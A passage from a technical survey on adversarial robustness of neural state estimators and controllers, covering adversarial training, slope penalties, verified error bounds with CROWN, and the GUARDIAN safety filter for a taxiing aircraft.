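| Against one-step attack | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| Against PGD | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who tested the second controller only with the attack from its training would have concluded that it was safe.

The zero in the last row has a similar limitation, because the test used PGD with the same settings as in training. On the ordinary controller, PGD caused more voltage violations than the one-step attack but lowered the reward less. Neither attack aimed directly at violations, so one that did might have caused some even in the last row.

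This network is a controller that picks commands from a fixed list, which is very different from estimating a state. However, the test ran in a closed loop, so it measured the effect on the system and not just the error in a prediction.

### A forecaster with memory

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) studied a network that is much closer to an estimator but is not part of a control loop. The network, Spacetime, predicts a series of numbers from its recent past. For example, it forecasts a customer's electricity use over the next 12 hours from the previous 84, and this forecast does not change the next reading. They prove that, under mild conditions, a simplified version of Spacetime can reproduce a Kalman predictor for stable linear systems with one measurement.

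Their PGD attack follows the gradient until the next step would trigger an anomaly detector, instead of using an ε. They then continued training the network on the attacked readings, with the correct forecasts as targets. The table shows the mean absolute error on three datasets before and after this training.

| Data | No attack, before | No attack, after | Attack, before | Attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
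| Road traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| Births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

The error under attack fell in all three cases, mostly because the forecasts became better in general rather than because the network became more resistant. Anand and Pappas attribute the general improvement to less overfitting. On river flow, the attack added 1.44 to the error before training and 2.75 after it. Road traffic was the only case where the attack clearly added less than before, by about 8%.

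The PGD attack on the births data was also very weak, adding only 1.2 to an error of 379, so training against it could hardly have made the network much more robust. In a test with a different detector, PGD left the untrained network's error at 379.5, while a cruder attack raised it to 922 just by rescaling the readings, without access to the network.

Anand and Pappas also derive a bound on the error an attack can cause. If they treat the network's layers as linear, the forecasts equal a matrix H times the readings. For a perturbation of l2 length 1, the largest possible change in the forecasts is then σ(H), the largest singular value of H. An l-infinity budget allows a length of up to ε√ℓ over ℓ readings, so the corresponding limit is

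ε · √ℓ · σ(H).

The entries of H contain powers of the matrices that carry the network's memory from one step to the next. If the memory of a reading grows by 5% per step, a reading from 83 steps ago counts about 57 times as much as the newest one, so an attacker gains a lot from a long window. If it shrinks by 5%, the old reading counts only 1.4% as much as the newest. The same applies to long-range forecasts, which the network makes by feeding its own predictions back in. An engineer could use this to choose a stable memory before any adversarial training. However, the bound covers only the linear version, and a trained network also has nonlinear layers.

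### Limiting the slopes directly

An attack on the linear estimator adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights to the error, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on steep slopes. Engineers can also add such a penalty without running an attack.

In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) applied a Jacobian penalty to classifiers. After ordinary training, they continued training with an added loss term equal to λ times the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian over the training examples. This adds one backward pass per step. On handwritten digits, the average size of the Jacobian fell from 0.14 to 0.03. But the penalty acts only at the training images, and squaring the entries suits perturbations bounded in the l2 norm better than those bounded in the l-infinity norm.

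Nguyen and Raff objected in the same year that a regression network must not become too insensitive to its input. When an aircraft moves, its camera image changes, and the estimate has to change with it. Their penalty compares the estimate for an image with the estimates for randomly perturbed copies of it. It applies only when the estimates differ by more than the difference between the true values for that image and its nearest neighbour in the training data.

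The most relevant of their six tasks is locating a CT scan slice along a patient's body. Under ten-step PGD with ε = 0.1, the penalty lowered the mean squared error from 522 to 321, but it raised the error without an attack from 94 to 145. On house prices, it halved the error under attack while barely raising the error without one. One weakness is that the penalty relies on random perturbations, which usually move an estimate much less than PGD does.

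Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) later combined the two ideas in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*. They used PGD to find the steepest change in the network's output near each training point and added that slope to the training loss. Their network was a tiny controller for a simulated drone, with six numbers as input. They then used verification software to check whether changes of up to 0.001 in each rescaled input could ever move the output by more than 0.01. The software ruled this out at 17.0% of the training points for the ordinary network and 23.9% for the one trained with the added slope term. They call the gain marginal and warn that other comparisons between the networks may partly reflect differences in how well each had learned its task.

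Penalties encourage gentle slopes but do not enforce them. A Lipschitz limit does. A network has the limit γ if

‖L(y + Δ) − L(y)‖ ≤ γ · ‖Δ‖

for every input and every perturbation. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common construction. No hidden layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so a chain of them can't either, and a scaling factor then sets γ for the whole network. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), such networks give a guarantee from a single forward pass. *Neural-ESO* (2026) applies a limit of this kind to a network that estimates disturbances inside a control loop, because the proof that the loop is stable depends on it.

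γ is hard to choose. With ε = 0.021 and 128 pixels, the perturbation can have an l2 length of up to 0.24. If images taken 1 m apart differ by a length of only 0.2, an estimator needs a γ of at least 5 m per unit to get both positions right, and the guarantee then allows an error of 1.2 m. A smaller γ would tighten the guarantee but make the network underestimate real movements.

No training method can remove this conflict entirely. If the images from two positions differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, an attacker with budget ε can turn both into the same image. The network's estimate for that image will be wrong for at least one of the positions, by at least half the distance between them.

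### The cost in everyday control

A less sensitive network may also be less accurate, which harms the control loop on every run, not just under attack. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, measured this on a wheeled robot that followed a person. They trained one of its networks, which recognised hand gestures for switching the robot on and off, against one-step attacks of 0, 1 and 2 grey levels and counted the misread gestures in seven scenarios.

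| Training budget | Accuracy without attack | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

A second network steered the robot using a laser scanner. The researchers trained it with a stricter method that guaranteed the robot would not drive forward into a close obstacle. With ordinary training, the robot completed all seven scenarios, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. With increasingly strict versions of the guarantee, it completed five, four and none.

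Both networks were classifiers. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, the 2022 follow-up by Lechner, Amini and colleagues, includes a network more like TaxiNet. It estimated the curvature of the road from a camera image and steered a car in a simulator. The researchers trained several versions with budgets from 0 to 8 grey levels and ran each one 400 times. Most of the networks with ordinary training stayed on the road in all 200 runs set in summer and winter, the seasons in their training data. At the larger budgets, no network drove safely. A larger network and a transformer, a newer design, performed better than the basic one.

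Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the benefit. Their driving runs measured only the loss, because nobody attacked the car. Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how common attacks are. If adversarial training prevents a crash in a share b of attacked runs and causes one in a share c of normal runs, it reduces crashes overall only when attacks occur in more than

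c / (b + c)

of all runs. With b = 80% and c = 5%, that is about 6%. For a taxiing aircraft that almost nobody will ever attack, even a small loss of everyday accuracy could be a bad bargain, unless a single successful attack would be far worse than an ordinary failure.

Newer results are more favourable. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* trained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. A linear formula can then recover the state from these numbers, so the two together act as a state estimator. The study started from a finished encoder, kept a frozen copy, and trained the encoder so that its output for a PGD-perturbed image matched the copy's output for the clean one. The table gives the error in the recovered state, in standardised units, under an attack that pulled the estimate towards a false state.

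| Encoder and task | Budget in grey levels | Attack, before | Attack, after | No attack, before | No attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dino WM, Wall | 8 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Le WM, Push-T | 8 | 2.36 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| r2Dreamer, walking robot | 16 | 4.20 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Cosmos 3, real robot data | 4 | 1.34 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Training the encoders to resist the attack hardly changed accuracy without an attack. When a planner used the Dino WM and Le WM encoders in a closed loop, with a new attack at every step, this training almost restored the normal success rate. Training the later part of the system instead hardly helped. If an encoder gives the same output for two different states, a later part that receives only that output cannot distinguish them.

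At 8 grey levels, one study found no safe driver, while the other found almost no loss of performance. The closed-loop planning took place in simple simulated scenes, while the car had to handle recorded roads in changing seasons. The encoders also had a finished network to imitate, and the researchers found it important to train on images from the task itself. No experiment has yet shown which of these differences explains the results. The encoder results may be the better guide for TaxiNet, because its runway images are simple and come from a simulator.

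### Resistance at one budget

Lechner and colleagues note that, even after good training, resistance to PGD does not guarantee robustness, because the search may miss the worst perturbation. Only a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget can provide that guarantee.

The result also applies only to the budget tested. Training with ε = 0.021 does not correct errors that appear at 0.03, and the network's slopes may be much steeper there.

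The choice of training images matters too, because most training sets for a taxiing aircraft will contain few views from the runway's edge, where a successful attack takes the aircraft. One remedy is to collect new training data from the closed loop. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026), a study of a neural estimator that became unstable in a flow-control loop, trained each new network on data from a closed-loop run of the previous controller. To serve as a defence against PGD, those runs would have to include attacks.

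Resistance to small pixel changes does not carry over to larger, natural changes. In the driving experiment, adversarial training made every type of network perform worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data.

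## Guaranteed error bounds and the safety filters that use them

Attacks and proofs together narrow down an estimator's worst error. For a given image, let W be the largest error that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Each perturbation that an attacker finds proves that W is at least as large as the error it produces. Verified bounds approach W from the other side, by proving that no perturbation within the budget can cause an error above a certain size:

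error found by PGD ≤ W ≤ verified bound

On the linear 128-pixel estimator both limits are 13.4 cm, so W is exactly 13.4 cm. On a real network the two limits usually differ. If PGD finds an error of 2 m and the verified bound is 3 m, W is between 2 m and 3 m, and only a better search or a tighter proof can narrow that range. Showing that an estimator is safe requires an upper limit, because an attack can only show that it is unsafe.

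A failed search gives little information about the upper limit on the error. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained classifiers to contain planted perturbations that change the answer, and counted as hidden only those that several strong attacks missed. Of the 26 networks, 22 had at least seven hidden perturbations. Most of these perturbations lay very close to the point where the classifier's answer changes. Such a miss would matter less on an estimator, because an error just above a threshold is hardly worse than one just below it. But PGD can also miss large errors, even on a tiny network.

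### Bounding a tiny network

Suppose that a network has two input pixels and two hidden units. Near one image, it computes

L = ReLU(Δ₁ + Δ₂) + ReLU(Δ₁ − Δ₂),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes to the pixels in grey levels and L is the estimate in metres. ReLU is the most common type of hidden unit. It passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. The clean estimate is 0 m, and with a budget of one grey level the largest possible estimate is 2 m. If both units have positive inputs, the sum is 2Δ₁, which is at most 2. If only one does, its input is at most 2.

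PGD from a random start reaches an error of 2 m three times out of four. In the other quarter of starts, both units have negative inputs, so the gradient is zero and the search stays at its starting point and returns an error of zero.

The crudest proof bounds each hidden unit separately. The input to each unit lies between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2 and the estimate can't exceed 4 m. This method doesn't account for both units depending on the same two pixels.

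CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, keeps track of that dependence. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lines are:

- above: u(z − l)/(u − l)
- below: a · z, for some a between 0 and 1

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the upper lines for the two units gives

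L ≤ (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2 + 1 + (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2 + 1 = Δ₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The second pixel cancels out, and the bound falls from 4 m to 3 m. It is still 1 m too high, because the upper line lies above the ReLU everywhere except at its two ends. At Δ₁ = 1 and Δ₂ = 0, for example, each unit outputs 1 but its line gives 1.5.

The slope a of the lower line also affects the bound. With a = 1 for both units, the lower bound on the estimate is 2Δ₁, or −2 m at worst. With a = 0 it is 0 m, which is the true minimum. Zhang and colleagues choose a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the line and the ReLU small. In this example their rule picks a = 1, the worse slope. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes instead.

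Splitting the problem into cases by the sign of each unit's input removes the rest of the gap, because a ReLU is a straight line once that sign is fixed and needs no approximation. The two units have four combinations of signs, and the largest estimates in these cases are 2, 2, 2 and 0 m, so the bound is exactly 2 m. With k such units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so verification software splits only where the bound is still too loose.

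In a deeper network, CROWN bounds the inputs to each layer in turn. To get an upper bound on an output, it then works backwards, replacing each unit with its upper line where the weight is positive and its lower line where the weight is negative, until it has a linear formula in the pixels. The largest value of that formula over the cube is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, the same sum as in the attacker's sign step. A larger ε usually gives a looser bound, since more units can switch between positive and negative inputs.

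For a network of m layers with n units each, CROWN's computation grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core, while an exact method could take hours on 300 units. CROWN's guarantees are weaker than the exact method's. On a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs, the average budget it could certify was 0.0017, less than half a grey level. The budget may be this small partly because the classifier really is fragile.

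### What verification software can do now

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with splitting. One benchmark joins the small taxi network to the network that Katz and colleagues trained to imitate the camera. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for variation in the scenery, so it is far easier to analyse than a network that takes pixels as input.

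Other benchmarks are built from cases that neither attacks nor proofs settle. One contains only images for which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found no adversarial example and a basic CROWN-type method could not prove robustness. Another used six classifiers trained to be provably robust, yet α,β-CROWN still left 2,994 of 60,000 checks undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A control loop that processes ten images a second can't wait that long, so a filter has to accept looser bounds.

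The software can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a failure without giving a valid example of it. The winner did so once and gave more than 3,000 correct answers.

### A safety margin that looks ahead

A bound on the estimate shows where the aircraft might be, but not whether it can still avoid the edge. The function c(x) gives only the present margin. An aircraft 9 m from the centreline has a margin of 1 m, but if it points 20° outwards, it will cross the edge, because it will move at least another 1.4 m sideways before it can straighten up.

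Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a margin that takes this motion into account. Its value function, V(x), is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if the controller always gives the best command and the disturbances always do the most harm. For the aircraft above, V is −0.4 m or lower. The calculation begins with V = c and works backwards in time, repeatedly replacing V(x) with

min( c(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) )

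until the values stop changing. The states where V is zero or more are the recoverable ones, from which some choice of commands keeps the machine safe whatever the disturbances do.

Engineers can compute V before the machine runs and store it on a grid. The calculation uses the physics and the safe set but not the network, so they can retrain the estimator without recomputing V.

### The GUARDIAN filter

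The GUARDIAN filter of Rober and colleagues combines the value function with verified bounds. At every time step it does the following:

1. It bounds the estimate. The attacker changed each entry by at most ε, so the true measurement lies within ε of the received one. CROWN bounds the network's output over that whole cube.
2. It widens these bounds by E₀, the largest error that the estimator makes without an attack. The result is a box of candidate states that must contain the true state.
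3. It tests the controller's command u by finding the lowest value that any candidate could have one step later: Φ(u) = min over candidates s and disturbances d of V(f(s, u, d)). If Φ(u) is zero or more, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise it replaces the command with the one that makes Φ as large as possible.

For example, suppose the linear estimator places the aircraft 9 m from the centreline and E₀ is 0.10 m. If an attack can shift the estimate by 0.134 m, the candidate distances run from 8.77 to 9.23 m.

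Wang, Huang and colleagues used the first half of this procedure earlier, in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*. They bound the network's output around the current measurement, then check whether the system could become unsafe within a set time. They point out that bounding one cube during operation is much easier than proving a limit for every image in advance. Their method does not produce a replacement command. They also assume E₀ is zero, because finding a valid E₀ is generally very hard.

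### What the theorem requires

Rober and colleagues prove that the true state stays recoverable at every step under these conditions:

- The attack never exceeds the known ε, and the ordinary error and the disturbances stay within their limits.
- The aircraft, or other machine, starts in a recoverable state.
- The command is a single number, such as a steering angle, or the system splits into parts that each have one. The landmark vehicle splits into sideways and forward motion.
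- Near the edge of the recoverable set, all the candidates share a safe direction, so that moving the command one way never lowers V for any of them.
- Whenever the filter steps in, the box is small enough to lie near that edge, where the shared direction exists.

Engineers can check the shared direction in advance. The size of the box depends on the current image, so the filter has to check it during operation.

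If Φ is zero or more for the chosen command, every candidate, including the true state, will be recoverable at the next step. If no command keeps all the candidates recoverable, the filter applies the most extreme command in the shared safe direction. Because the true state was recoverable, some command would have kept it recoverable, and the extreme command is at least as good for it. The true state therefore stays recoverable even if some of the other candidates do not.

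This happened in the taxi simulation between 233 m and 236 m along the runway, where some candidates lay beyond the runway's edge. The filter commanded the maximum right turn of 12°, and the aircraft stayed on the runway.

The argument would fail if the box reached both edges of the runway, because steering away from one edge could take the aircraft off the other.

### A sensor that is worse at one end

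The example with one number and a safe range from −1 to 1 shows how the box changes with the state. Its estimator is a formula, not a trained network:

L(y) = 4 · sigmoid(4y) − 3, where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The matching sensor is y = −¼ · ln(4/(x + 3) − 1). The paper omits the first minus sign, but without it the formula would not be the inverse of L. With no attack the estimate is perfect, so E₀ = 0.

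At a given estimate x̂, the slope of L is (x̂ + 3)(1 − x̂), which is about 4.0 at x̂ = −0.95 and 0.2 at x̂ = 0.95. A change of −0.1 in the reading therefore moves the estimate by about −0.40 at the lower end but only −0.02 at the upper end. The table lists the candidates for both budgets.

| Estimate | ε | Lowest candidate | Highest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0.1 | −1.35 | −0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
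| −0.95 | 0.2 | −1.72 | −0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The controller first steers towards −0.95 and later towards 0.95. At the upper end every candidate is safe, so the filter lets the estimate reach 0.95. At the lower end the filter has to intervene when the lowest candidate reaches −1, which by the formulas above happens at an estimate of about −0.61 for ε = 0.1 and −0.24 for ε = 0.2. The filter would stop the machine there even without an attack, so the guarantee also restricts normal operation.

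In this example, the guarantee fails only if the candidates extend below −0.9899 and above 0.9899 at the same time. Between these limits, no single command can take the machine out of the range. According to the formulas, the smallest budget at which the guarantee could fail is about ε = 0.75.

### Three control-barrier methods on the same example

Many other safety filters use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. For example, if the margin can lose at most a tenth of its current size per step, it never reaches zero. The filter picks the command closest to the controller's own among those that respect this limit. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) sets out this standard form, which uses the true state. Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three versions of this filter that allow for errors in the state estimate.

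*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) presents the measurement-robust version, which tightens the limit according to a bound on the estimation error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) presents the robust version, which adds a correction that engineers can design without knowing how large the uncertainty is. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* presents a third version, which adapts that correction while the machine is running so that the filter is less conservative.

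For the comparison, Rober and colleagues added the full ε to every reading, which put the true state at the lowest candidate throughout.

| Filter | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Safe, reaches the upper goal | Safe, more cautious at the lower end |
| Measurement-robust | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | No valid barrier function, and the optimisation fails |
| Robust | Safe, but equally cautious at both ends | Guarantees only an enlarged range |
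| Adaptive robust | Leaves the range at the lower end | Guarantees only an enlarged range |

The robust version performs worse here because it uses one worst-case error for all states, while the actual error is much larger at the lower end. The measurement-robust version used the same candidate bounds as GUARDIAN, so its extra conservatism comes from the barrier condition.

Rober and colleagues designed this single example to bring out such differences, and none of the three competing methods was made for adversarial attacks. A sensor with the same sensitivity everywhere would probably have narrowed the gap to the robust version. The result at ε = 0.2 is more informative, because attacks tend to cause larger errors than ordinary noise, and the barrier methods lose their guarantees when errors are large.

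### Running times and simulated runs

On an ordinary desktop processor, GUARDIAN took 0.032 s per step in the taxi problem, about a third of the 0.1 s between images. It took 0.0042 s in the landmark problem. The landmark vehicle has more state variables, but its network is smaller, and bounding the network seems to take most of the computing time.

To test the theorem, Rober and colleagues simulated 100,000 possible taxi runs, each with a random candidate starting state and random disturbances. All of them stayed on the runway. After every step, the simulation moved any state that had left the current box back into it, because a state outside the box would not fit the received image. This procedure assumes that the box is correct, so the runs support the claim that the filter's commands protect the candidates, but they could not have revealed an error in the bounds or a value of E₀ that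 was too small. Random disturbances are also less severe than the worst case that the theorem covers.

### Where the guarantee ends

The value function needs a grid over all the states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. The landmark problem avoids this growth because it splits into two parts with two variables each. Rober and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with a learned approximation, but that approximation would need its own error bound.

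The guarantee also no longer holds once the attack exceeds ε. If engineers set ε = 0.1 in the one-number example and the attacker adds 0.2 to each reading, the filter holds the estimate at −0.61 and calculates that the true state is no lower than −1. The true state is actually −1.39, and the filter cannot detect the mistake from the reading it receives.

Choosing a very large ε does not solve the problem, because the box grows, the filter interferes more with normal operation, and eventually no shared safe direction remains.

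E₀ may be the weakest premise for TaxiNet. The network has mistaken a side marking for the centreline, so a valid E₀ would have to include errors of that size. Test images can show that E₀ is too small, but they can't prove that it is large enough. Because the filter uses the same E₀ everywhere, allowing for large errors on one stretch of runway makes it more cautious on all the others.

### Checking the loop in advance

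Engineers can also check a finished controller before anyone uses it, instead of correcting its commands as it runs. Lin and colleagues do this with a value function that keeps the controller fixed and assumes the worst disturbances and estimation errors within their limits. If the value at the starting state is positive, no sequence of disturbances and errors within those limits can cause a failure within the chosen time. They used this method in their safety proof for the taxiing aircraft.

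The taxi controller is simple enough for them to find the exact worst error at each state, and each value function took at most two seconds to compute on a graphics processor. For a neural-network controller, they used α,β-CROWN to bound the commands it might give. In their example, a rover drives around obstacles in the dark, and its position error grows by 0.1 m per second until it switches on its headlights. They compared a conventional planner with a network that imitates it. The region from which they could not rule out a collision was larger for the network, partly because it imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds were loose.

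Random testing did much worse. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each grid point, with random errors, and still missed many states from which the planner could crash. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would hardly have helped. As with random noise against TaxiNet, errors drawn at random rarely push in the same direction.

The choice of proof method also affects the size of the region marked as unsafe. In a simpler rover problem, a widely used tool called NNV passes boxes of possible states from one step to the next, so the error in each box carries over to the following one. The region NNV marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one marked by the method it was compared with.

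An advance check needs error limits that hold for every state the machine might visit, whereas GUARDIAN computes them for the image it has just received. However, the advance check covers the controller as built and adds nothing to the control loop. Lin and colleagues also used it to calculate how long the rover could safely drive with its lights off. An engineer can use both, choosing steering gains with the advance check and using the filter to handle images on which the network is unusually sensitive.

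### Error limits for estimators with memory

GUARDIAN's box applies to a network that reads a fixed set of measurements. If a filter such as a Kalman filter carries its estimate forward, past attacks affect the present error, and the designer needs a limit over the whole history. Stafström and colleagues derive one for linear systems that return to rest by themselves, again for an attacker who replaces every reading but stays within the alarm threshold, ν. If the disturbances stay below D, the error under attack is at most

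G₁ · D + G₂ · ν,

where G₁ is the peak gain from disturbances to the error while the attacker controls the readings, and G₂ is the peak gain from the attacker's changes. Without an attack the limit is G₀ · D. Engineers can compute all three gains in advance, and the result holds for any attack that stays below the alarm threshold.

In an example with two state variables, D is 0.5 and the gains are G₀ = 2.44, G₁ = 9.97 and G₂ = 8.36. The lowest threshold that rules out false alarms is 1.72. The error limit is then 1.22 without an attack and 19.37 with one. Even at a threshold of zero, the limit under attack would be about 5, because the false readings contain no information about the disturbances and the filter can no longer correct for them.

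Stafström and colleagues then tested a safety filter with a barrier function. When the filter allowed for an error of 1.22, it kept the system safe in normal operation. But an attack steered the estimate deep into the safe set, so the filter stopped intervening and the true state settled outside the safe set. With an allowance of 19.37, the system stayed safe with and without the attack. A filter proved safe for ordinary noise may therefore give no protection against an attack, even one that never triggers the alarm.

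An allowance sixteen times as large can make a system too cautious to be useful. Stafström and colleagues therefore redesign the estimator to rely less on its measurements, which lowers the error limit under attack but usually raises the limit without an attack. Lowering the alarm threshold also helps. In simulations of 1,000 random systems, they could often cut the threshold by a quarter without causing many more false alarms.
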